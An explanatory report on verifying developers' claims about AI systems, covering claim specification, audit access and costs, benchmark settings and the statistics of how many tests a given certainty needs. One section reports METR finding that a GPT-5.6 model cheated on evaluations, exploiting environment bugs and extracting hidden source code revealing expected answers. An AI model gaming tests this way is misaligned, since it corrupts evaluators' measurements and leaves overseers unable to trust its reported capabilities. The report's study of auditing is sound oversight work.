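# Verifying claims about AI systems and the cost of third-party audits

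## What does it mean to verify a claim about an AI system?

AI developers publish many claims about their systems. A new language model usually comes with a system card or model card, which describes what the model can do, how it performed in tests and what safeguards surround it. Developers also make claims about their own conduct, such as that they keep customers' data out of training or test for dangerous abilities before a release. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators act on these claims, but few of them can tell on their own whether the claims are true. Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true, and the most organised way to do this is an audit by an independent third party. The cost of verification depends a good deal on exactly what the developer has claimed.

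### Claims

A claim here is a statement by a developer, about a system or its own conduct, that evidence could show to be true or false. The idea comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and other institutions. They called a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be falsified and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. They added that the certainty anyone can reach varies with the claim and the context.

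Brundage and colleagues' examples of developers' claims show why precision matters for verification. One is a promise to adhere to the data usage protocols the company has specified. An investigator who has the protocols and the records of data use can compare the two. Another is a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, and it is hard to think of a record that would refute it. Given how little information companies make public, Brundage and colleagues thought this vagueness was perhaps the most critical obstacle to checking developers' claims.

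This kind of verification can give varying degrees of certainty, unlike formal verification, a branch of computer science in which someone proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. A formal proof gives certainty, subject to its assumptions. Most claims about AI systems will never be formally proven, so checking a claim will realistically make it look more or less likely than before.

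The 2020 report borrows a framework from safety engineering, where nuclear and aviation companies have long had to argue their case to regulators. The framework separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with building a weapon. The evidence might be transcripts of 1,000 test requests. The argument, which is often the weak part, is that the test requests resemble what real malicious users would type. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief, presents the same point as three questions: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did the developer test, and does the test support the claim?

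### Verification, evaluation and audit

People in the field use "verification" and "evaluation" loosely. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a laboratory that puts 1,000 medical questions to a chatbot and counts the wrong answers is evaluating the chatbot. If the laboratory uses that count to decide whether the developer's claim of an error rate below 2% is true, it is also verifying the claim.

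An audit is broader than either. The glossary defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its stated information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The standards matter because a claim might pass any check and still be worth nothing to the public. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer claiming only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor who also holds the company to its written policies, the law or good industry practice is harder to satisfy.

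*Audit Cards* (2025) points out that an audit of an AI system usually relies on an evaluation. This might be a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), red-teaming (testers trying to provoke bad behaviour) or an uplift study (a measure of how much a model helps people with a task). Any flaws in the evaluation therefore carry over to the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines terms and also argues for more auditing. Its lead author heads AVERI, an organisation that launched in January 2026 and promotes auditing. The definitions are useful even to readers who disagree with that argument.

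### The parties, and what the auditor can see

Verification involves a developer who makes a claim, an auditor who checks it, and a relying party who acts on the auditor's conclusion. The relying party may be a customer, an insurer, an investor, a regulator or another state. This arrangement exists because the developer has a stake in the answer, and most outsiders, though impartial, don't have enough of the developer's information to check the claim themselves.

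The problem is harder between states because no higher authority can force a government to keep an agreement. Brundage et al. (2026) think rival governments are unlikely to open their AI companies to each other's inspectors, and suggest using independent auditors as go-betweens.

A relying party typically sees a conclusion and perhaps a redacted report, but seldom the evidence, and it can easily read too much into what it sees. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but the auditor's task is narrower.

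How much an auditor can find out depends first on access to the model, which comes in three grades:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send queries and read the outputs, and nothing else. Most third-party evaluations today work this way.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information. This may include the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes out before answering, or its logits, the raw scores from which it derives the probability of each possible next word.
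- White-box access opens everything: the weights (the numbers that training has set and that determine the model's behaviour), the architecture, the training data and all internal computations.

Even white-box access covers only the model, so it can't show an auditor whether managers overruled the safety team or whether the company runs a second, less restricted model for its own staff. Verifying claims about the company's conduct requires other kinds of access. Those listed by Brundage and colleagues include board minutes, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with employees.

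Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. In an account relayed by MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers describe a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. They expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

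### False passes and false alarms

A check can err by accepting a false claim (a false pass) or rejecting a true one (a false alarm). A false pass harms the relying party, which trusts a system it should have avoided. A false alarm harms the developer and the customers who go without a system that would have served them well.

A very simple audit shows how the errors arise. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates an auditor who can check only some of a set of factual claims, picks those at random, and passes the whole set if every claim in the sample has support. If a document makes 20 claims and 2 are false, an auditor who checks 5 will miss both false ones 55% of the time, and one who checks 10 will miss both 24% of the time. The developer can raise the rate of false passes without correcting anything. If the developer adds 20 true claims, the auditor who checks 5 will pass the document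 76% of the time.

False alarms cannot occur in that simulation because it uses a benchmark whose compilers had already labelled each claim as supported or not. Real auditors sometimes misread the evidence. If an auditor wrongly rejects one in every 50 true claims, and the mistakes are independent, then under the same strict rule a check of 5 claims will fail a completely truthful document about 10% of the time, and a check of 10 claims about 18% of the time. Checking more claims therefore reduces false passes but increases false alarms. The auditor can avoid this trade-off by rechecking each apparent failure before announcing it, but that adds work.

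### What a check costs

Besides money, verifying a claim takes computing power and skilled labour. It also causes delay and exposes the developer's secrets. Auditors' fees are a separate subject.

Checking a claim can take a lot of computing, because every test question takes processing time and a large evaluation may involve many thousands of questions. In the extreme case, an outsider could check a claim only by repeating the developer's work, and almost nobody outside the industry has the machines to do that. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked governments to pay for computing at universities so that researchers there could verify companies' claims.

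Skilled labour may be scarcer than machines. If laws make developers disclose what data they trained on, someone has to check that the disclosures are accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that the agencies now in charge of privacy and consumer protection probably lack the AI expertise even to investigate complaints. The paper compares this with food labels, which are also laborious to verify, though the feasibility of checking them does not depend on a technology that is still changing. Auditing a whole AI company requires expertise in model testing, information security and corporate governance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that some auditing firms will have to subcontract or form consortia to cover all of it.

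Delay harms the developer if a release has to wait for the result. It also harms the relying party, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and a slow check, however thorough, may describe an outdated version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Developers also have good reasons to refuse access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, competitors would like to know how a company trained its model, and a description of how a safeguard works can help a criminal get around it. But *Don't Trust the Process* observes that developers may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform, and that restricted access, which companies commonly justify by trade secrets, privacy and security, makes this easier.

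Much current research tries to reduce this last cost. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how a third party could get trustworthy evidence about a model without unrestricted access to its weights or the company's infrastructure. Companies can already use less technical methods, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive documents on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as they do for financial auditors and prospective buyers.

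Reducing one of the four costs can increase another. A developer that shows the auditor very little protects its secrets, but the auditor must then take more on trust or test it indirectly. The 2026 paper predicts that cost and time will rise with the level of assurance (the confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves), because at higher levels the auditor assumes less and checks more directly. It also predicts that automation will lower some of the costs, but that some will always remain.

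### How many published claims can an outsider check today?

Two studies at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic conferences, measured this. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information that came with it. Chaudhury devised a rubric for the study with six fields for scoring whether a reader could reproduce a claim. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had described the test procedure incompletely, or outsiders could not access the evaluation setting.

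Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the figure is imprecise. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw from everything developers publish, the true share could plausibly lie between 13% and 33%. A different rubric might also change the figure. Some of the other 79% may well be true, and an auditor with private access might settle many of them quickly.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the policy of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated,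 and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. That range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for how another reader might grade the same claims, and "well supported" leaves room for judgement. The sample also mixes developers' own reports with HELM's, which come from an outside evaluator.

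The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things, so one should not be read as a correction of the other. A document can support a claim well and still omit what an outsider would need to repeat the test. Most claims in each study fell short of the top grade. The weak results for safety claims are more worrying, since a regulator or an insurer would most want to check those claims.

Sometimes a claim can't be checked because a small piece of basic information is missing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims about models that engineers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. It could not numerically assess 5 of the 16 eligible claims. One of the 5 reported enough information, but about a quantity that the audit's method could not score. The other 4 lacked the number of test cases, the original model's score for comparison, or the figures behind a chart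 that was available only as an image. Two of those 4 are among the most-cited results in the field.

Such gaps in a claim's specification are easy to fix, because the developer usually already has the missing facts and only needs to write them down, such as which version it tested, on what inputs, and how large an error it allows. Lack of access is harder to fix, because granting access exposes secrets.

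## Does a more precise claim cost more to check?

A claim can be more precise because it is better defined, which usually makes it cheaper to check, or because it is more demanding, which makes it more expensive. A claim is well defined if the developer and the auditor agree on what evidence would settle it, so they don't have to argue about what counts. It is demanding if it allows only a small error, requires high confidence, covers many inputs or a long period, or has to hold up even if nobody trusts the developer.

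How well defined a claim is doesn't determine how much it demands. "Our assistant gave no usable help on these 50 requests on 3 March" is very well defined but demands little, so an auditor with the logs might check it in an afternoon. "Our assistant will never cause harm" is extremely demanding but barely defined. In practice, developers often add definitions and demands together, which makes the definitions seem to be what raises the cost of checking.

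Auditors can keep their work affordable by defining it well. In September 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and specified the two claims it was examining: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties. For the capability testing, it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. People could still disagree about what "dramatically" means, and checking whether Anthropic had complied with its policies would require a different audit.

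### From "our assistant is safe" to a testable claim

A claim's specification is everything that determines its meaning: the property, the system version, the range of inputs, the tolerance, the confidence level, the period and the developer's assumed honesty. An invented example shows how each part affects the auditor's workload.

Suppose a developer announces that "our assistant is safe" without defining "safe". The developer could cite a low rate of medical errors, a critic could cite a leaked password, and both would be talking about safety. An auditor could run tests for a year without settling whether the claim is true.

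The developer then says, "Our assistant does not give usable help with making chemical weapons." This specifies the property to check, so the claim no longer covers medical errors or passwords. But someone has to decide what "usable" means and grade the answers. A program can set aside flat refusals, but a chemist has to read the rest, and two chemists may disagree about a half-helpful answer. The claim is also absolute, so one bad answer refutes it, and testers can't confirm it however many good answers they collect.

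Next the developer limits the claim to "this version, in this configuration". The configuration includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use, such as web search. The auditor no longer has to examine every product the developer sells under the same name. But it has to confirm that customers are getting the version it tested, and its conclusion lapses when the developer changes a filter.

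The words "requests of this kind" set the range of inputs, so the parties have to write down which kind they mean. The range might cover only single questions in English, or also long conversations, other languages and jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards). Each addition means more requests to write and more answers to grade. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer a narrow range, but a relying party worried about determined criminals would want jailbreaks included.

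So far the claim allows no failures. The developer now changes it to "usable help on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of this kind, at 95% confidence", which an auditor can support by sampling. If the auditor sees no failures, the measured rate is zero, and the claim allows the true rate to be higher by at most 1 in 1,000, which is the tolerance. The confidence level means that the auditor's procedure would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time if repeated. Meeting both conditions takes about 3,000 randomly chosen requests with no failures, whereas a claim of fewer than 1 in 100 would take about 300 at the same confidence level.

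Adding "for six months" means that one test is no longer enough. If the auditor repeats the test every month, the 3,000 requests become 18,000. The auditor would have less work if they confirmed that nobody had changed the system and retested only after a change, but that requires records from inside the company. Even if the system stays the same, users keep inventing jailbreaks, so the requests that arrive in the sixth month may be harder to refuse than those in the first.

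The last addition is "even if the developer knows the test", which removes the assumption that the developer is honest. The developer could train the model on any requests it has seen, so the auditor needs new, secret ones for each round. The auditor also has to disguise them as ordinary traffic so that the developer can't recognize them.

Asking the developer and believing the answers is much cheaper. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This seems a sensible way to save money, as long as people who rely on the evaluation know that its conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's word.

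Requests about chemical weapons are short, but a claim about what a model can do over several days of work needs long test cases. Each one is expensive because the auditor needs to know how long a skilled person would take. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of their work and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

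### How much depends on the scoring rule

Paying for more test cases doesn't help much if the parties haven't agreed how to score them. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

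METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. Under METR's usual rule, the confidence interval spans a factor of eight, so the choice of rule changes the result more than sampling error does. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which rule to use. The sample still matters, because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

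The rule for scoring cheating also determines which model looks stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol falls below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* converts the highest figure to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

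Each rule suits a different question. Someone deciding whether to use the model for programming work would want cheating to count as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might want to give some credit for finding the exploits, although an exploit that works on a test may be useless elsewhere. A claim about Sol's time horizon is therefore not well defined unless it includes the rule, even if the figure is precise.

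METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could support this less demanding claim even though it couldn't establish an exact number, but it had to get some of the evidence from the developer.

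### The settings behind a benchmark score

Cheating is unusual, but ordinary settings can also change what a score means. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, they come from 12 open-source software projects written in Python, and the model has to write a fix that works. The claim "Our model solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified" is less well defined than it looks because it omits which problems the developer ran, what tools the model had and how many runs were averaged.

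Anthropic changed these settings between releases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran 489 of the 500 problems and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and switched off the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning back on and averaged 25 runs. For Mythos and Opus 4.7, it went back to five runs and used maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI was more consistent, using a subset of 477 problems from o3-mini onwards and averaging four runs where it described its method. Because the two companies used different sets of problems, their scores were never directly comparable. Epoch AI, an independent research group, runs 484 problems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded its scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its attempts).

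Averaging 25 runs instead of five costs five times as much and makes the score steadier without systematically raising or lowering it. Leaving out problems can shift the score a little. A model that solves 75% of OpenAI's 477 problems would score between about 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

The scaffold can matter even more. The technical notes *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on Anthropic's 489 problems in the plain set-up and 70.3%, or 6.6 percentage points higher, when the scaffold used extra computing power to make parallel attempts and rank them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose 6 points over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A reader who compares two scores without knowing the settings could therefore mistake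 the effect of a new scaffold for six months of progress.

When Anthropic described how it tested an earlier model, it noted that developers had greatly improved results by optimising the scaffold without changing the model. An outsider who has to reconstruct unrecorded settings may spend days on it and still not know whether a different result means the claim was false.

### One score, several claims

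Even a score with fully documented settings may not support the claim a developer draws from it. Stanford HAI argues that the validity of a measurement (how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of it) depends on the claim as well as the test. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which can be measured directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract and cannot. A high score on a mathematics test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

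The brief applies this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. It considers three claims that a developer might make after a high score:

- The model can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
- The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, such as questions from medicine and engineering, and questions that require a written answer.
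- The model has general reasoning abilities. GPQA largely fails to support this. A developer would have to show, among other things, that the test covers different types of reasoning and that the results carry over to tasks outside science, such as logical puzzles.

Stanford HAI reached these verdicts by asking whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures what it is meant to measure, generalises to other settings, and takes account of how people will use the result. It calls its scoring subjective, and another assessor might rate the middle claim higher or lower, but the gap between the first and last claims is hard to dispute.

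The three claims would also cost very different amounts to verify. An auditor can check the first by running 448 questions and marking the answers. For the last, the parties would first have to agree on what general reasoning is, and the auditor would then need new tests and studies of whether those tests predict performance elsewhere. An auditor who only reruns GPQA and confirms the score has not verified the broader claims.

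### Can a claim be exact and miss the point?

If narrow claims are much cheaper to verify, developers and auditors may settle for precise claims that leave out what people cared about. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection to METR's time horizons. METR scores its tasks automatically, so each task needs an answer that a program can recognise. METR has acknowledged that this tends to make the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. The tasks also involve no other autonomous agents, and few require the model to use a limited resource well. A customer who wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job cares about all of these aspects of the work.

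SWE-bench Verified shows that automatic scoring can go wrong even on the narrow question of whether code works. OpenAI reviewed the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, and found that at least 59.4% of them (at least 82 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also worried that scores could be too high, because models may have seen the published problems and solutions in training. An auditor could reproduce a score on this benchmark exactly and still not know how often the model writes working code.

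In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of roughly three- to fourfold. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure and extrapolated his benchmark figures from a general index of capability.

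These are good reasons to distrust a narrow claim presented as a broad one, but making the claim vaguer wouldn't help. "Our model is an excellent programmer" has the same gaps as a benchmark score, and they are harder to see. Developers can often define what critics find missing from these benchmarks. A developer could claim, for example, that the people who maintain a software project would accept at least half of the model's fixes without changes. That claim is well defined and much closer to what a customer wants to know. It also costs more to check, because experienced programmers would have to read every fix.

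## How many tests does a given certainty require?

Once a developer and an auditor agree on what a claim means, the auditor has to decide how many cases to test. Two rules from elementary statistics mostly determine the number. One applies when the claim states a rate, such as "maintainers would accept half of our model's fixes", and the other when it puts failures below some limit. Both assume that the auditor picks cases at random from the inputs the claim covers and that the test results are independent of each other.

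### Estimating a rate

Suppose the true success rate is p and the auditor tests n cases. The measured rate will differ from p by luck, and the typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. When n is large, the measured rate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. If the claim has a tolerance of d, the auditor needs 1.96 standard errors to be no larger than d. Solving for n gives:

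n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so an auditor who has no idea of the true rate can use that value without risking too few tests. A tolerance of 5 percentage points then requires 385 tests, and a tolerance of 1 point requires 9,604. Because d is squared, a tolerance five times smaller requires 25 times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect. It replaces 1.96 with 2.58, which raises the 9,604 tests to about 16,600.

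The formula doesn't include the number of users, so an auditor needs the same 385 tests whether the system answers ten thousand requests a day or ten billion.

The further a rate is from 50%, the fewer tests it takes to measure it to a given tolerance. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within 1 point takes 3,458 tests. A good model therefore needs fewer tests than a mediocre one at the same tolerance, but it often needs a tighter tolerance. An error of 1 point hardly matters when the failure rate is 50%, but it makes a measured failure rate of 0.5% almost meaningless.

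### Showing that failures are rare

For claims about rare failures, the auditor can ask a simpler question: how many tests in a row must the system pass? A system that fails on a fraction p of requests gets through one random request with probability 1 − p, and through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system that fails at exactly the limit should pass the whole test no more than 5% of the time. That gives:

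n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small

At 95% confidence, showing that failures are rarer than 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. Showing that they are rarer than 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about 3 million. These numbers are roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

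Showing that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer tests than measuring it. An auditor would need about 96,000 tests to measure a failure rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, because that precision requires about 96 failures.

### The price of false alarms

Allowing no failures keeps the test short, but systems that meet the limit often fail it. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true failure rate is 0.05%, so the claim is true. The chance that 2,995 random requests produce no failures is 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%, so the system fails the test about 78% of the time. A system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate still fails about 26% of the time. To have a 97% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate of about a hundredth of the limit.

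The auditor can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures and testing more requests to compensate. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the options include:

| Failures allowed | Requests to test | Chance of failing a system whose true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 78% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 61% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 43% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 18% |

All four tests pass a system exactly at the limit only 5% of the time, so in that respect they protect the relying party equally well. The roughly 16,000 extra requests in the last row mainly protect the developer.

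The auditor has to choose a row before testing starts. An auditor who sees one failure and then switches to a longer test has given the system a second chance, so the 5% no longer holds. The same problem arises if a developer can commission new audits until the system passes one. A system exactly at the limit would pass at least one of ten separate zero-failure tests about 40% of the time.

Reliability engineers call the chance of a false alarm producer's risk and the chance of a false pass consumer's risk. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how the two risks trade off when engineers run a system until it has failed a set number of times and reject it if the failures come too early. If the engineers stop at the first failure and hold producer's risk at 5%, then more than half the time they will accept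 a system that is ten times less reliable than required. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting such a system to about 1% but triples the expected length of the test.

### Failures too rare to count

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were writing about software for uses such as aircraft control, where engineers have traditionally wanted a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

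Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the human record in the United States of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars had no higher rate of reported crashes than human drivers would take only 1.6 million miles without one, or about a month.

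A chatbot is easier to test than a car because an auditor can send it thousands of requests at once. Butler and Finelli considered a system that handles only one input a day in real use but that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input. Showing one-in-a-billion reliability then takes about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They added that someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking outputs is the main difficulty in testing AI systems. If an expert spent three minutes on each of the 3 million answers behind a one-in-a-million claim, the reading alone would take 150,000 hours.

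Developers may try to avoid running so many tests by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model gives usable help on 1% of requests for help with a weapon, and a separate filter fails to stop 1% of the same requests. If these failures are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. An auditor could verify each 1% rate with about 300 clean tests, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 30,000. But a jailbreak that works on the model may also get past the filter. Without the assumption of independence, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

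Aviation engineers similarly hoped to make software reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program, with a vote among the versions to override any that went wrong. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When software is more reliable, testers may never see this problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more common than the calculation assuming independence implies, but 100 years of testing would probably reveal none.

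Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. A developer that claims one failure in a billion requests is therefore relying on something other than test results, such as a proof or an argument about the design.

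### What raises the count

The two basic rules give the minimum, and several common complications push the number higher.

Test items are often related. An auditor can easily turn 100 requests into 3,000 by rewording each one 30 times, but a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With k = 30 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent requests. Running the same question 25 times has the same limitation, because it averages out the model's randomness without adding new questions.

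Covering small groups of users with a random sample also takes many more tests. If a claim has to hold for speakers of a language that accounts for 5% of requests, a random sample needs about 59,900 requests to include 2,995 in that language. An auditor who can select requests by language needs only 2,995 per language. But testing more languages raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a claim limits the failure rate to 0.1% in each of ten languages, and the true rate is 0.01% in all of them. The system will still fail at least one of the ten zero-failure tests about 95% of the time.

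Comparing two similar models takes more tests than measuring either one, because both scores contain sampling error. Measuring a success rate of 80% to within 1 point takes about 6,100 questions. An auditor needs a separate set of about 24,600 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at 95% confidence, a difference between success rates of 80% and 81%. Giving both models the same questions can lower that number considerably, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

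The required mileage rises steeply as the difference to be detected shrinks. Kalra and Paddock found that showing that autonomous vehicles have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would take 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Showing a 5% improvement with an 80% chance of success would take 215 billion miles. They treated the human death rate as a known number to keep the estimate low. The rate is uncertain and has been falling for decades, so a proper comparison would take even more driving.

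In the preprint *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, compared 64 pairs of published AI scores on four benchmarks, mostly for models from 2023 and 2024. In 19% of the pairs, the gap was too small to distinguish from luck, and another 5% were borderline. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 0.4 points apart, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, none of the three pairs was clearly distinguishable. These counts are approximate because Wang used the margin for a single score. The margin for a difference would be about 40% wider if the models had answered separate questions, but may be narrower than that because they answered the same ones.

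A change to the system can invalidate tests the auditor has already run. If a system passes 2,000 requests, fails the next, and the developer fixes the fault, the auditor should strictly restart the count, because the fix may have altered other answers. Butler and Finelli examined models that try to avoid this by predicting a program's reliability from its history of repairs. In the data they used, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure rate of one in a billion, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

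Even without a deliberate change, performance may drift as the world or the users change. Wang suggests dividing the tolerance by the fastest plausible drift to find how long a result stays valid. If an error measure could worsen by 1 point a month and the claim allows 2 points, the result expires after two months. For an imagined trading system with faster drift and a tighter tolerance, it expires after 17 hours. Both examples are illustrations based on rates of drift that Wang assumed, not measured.

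### Why calibration takes more tests than accuracy

Wang mainly studies calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration matters, for example, to a hospital that wants a doctor to review only the model's low-confidence answers.

To measure calibration error, an auditor usually sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence. The auditor then finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Because the differences are absolute, chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out, so even a perfectly calibrated model will seem to have some error.

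The number of bins involves a compromise. Let ε be the model's error rate, m the number of tests and B the number of bins. Let L be the fastest that the gap can change as confidence changes. Within a bin the gap may vary by as much as L/B, which wide bins conceal. Luck contributes about √(εB/m), which grows as the bins get narrower and hold fewer answers. The two are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and the resulting error is about:

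(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang argues that no method based on randomly chosen questions can do better in the worst case. The proof leaves a gap between the best known method and the theoretical limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of m.

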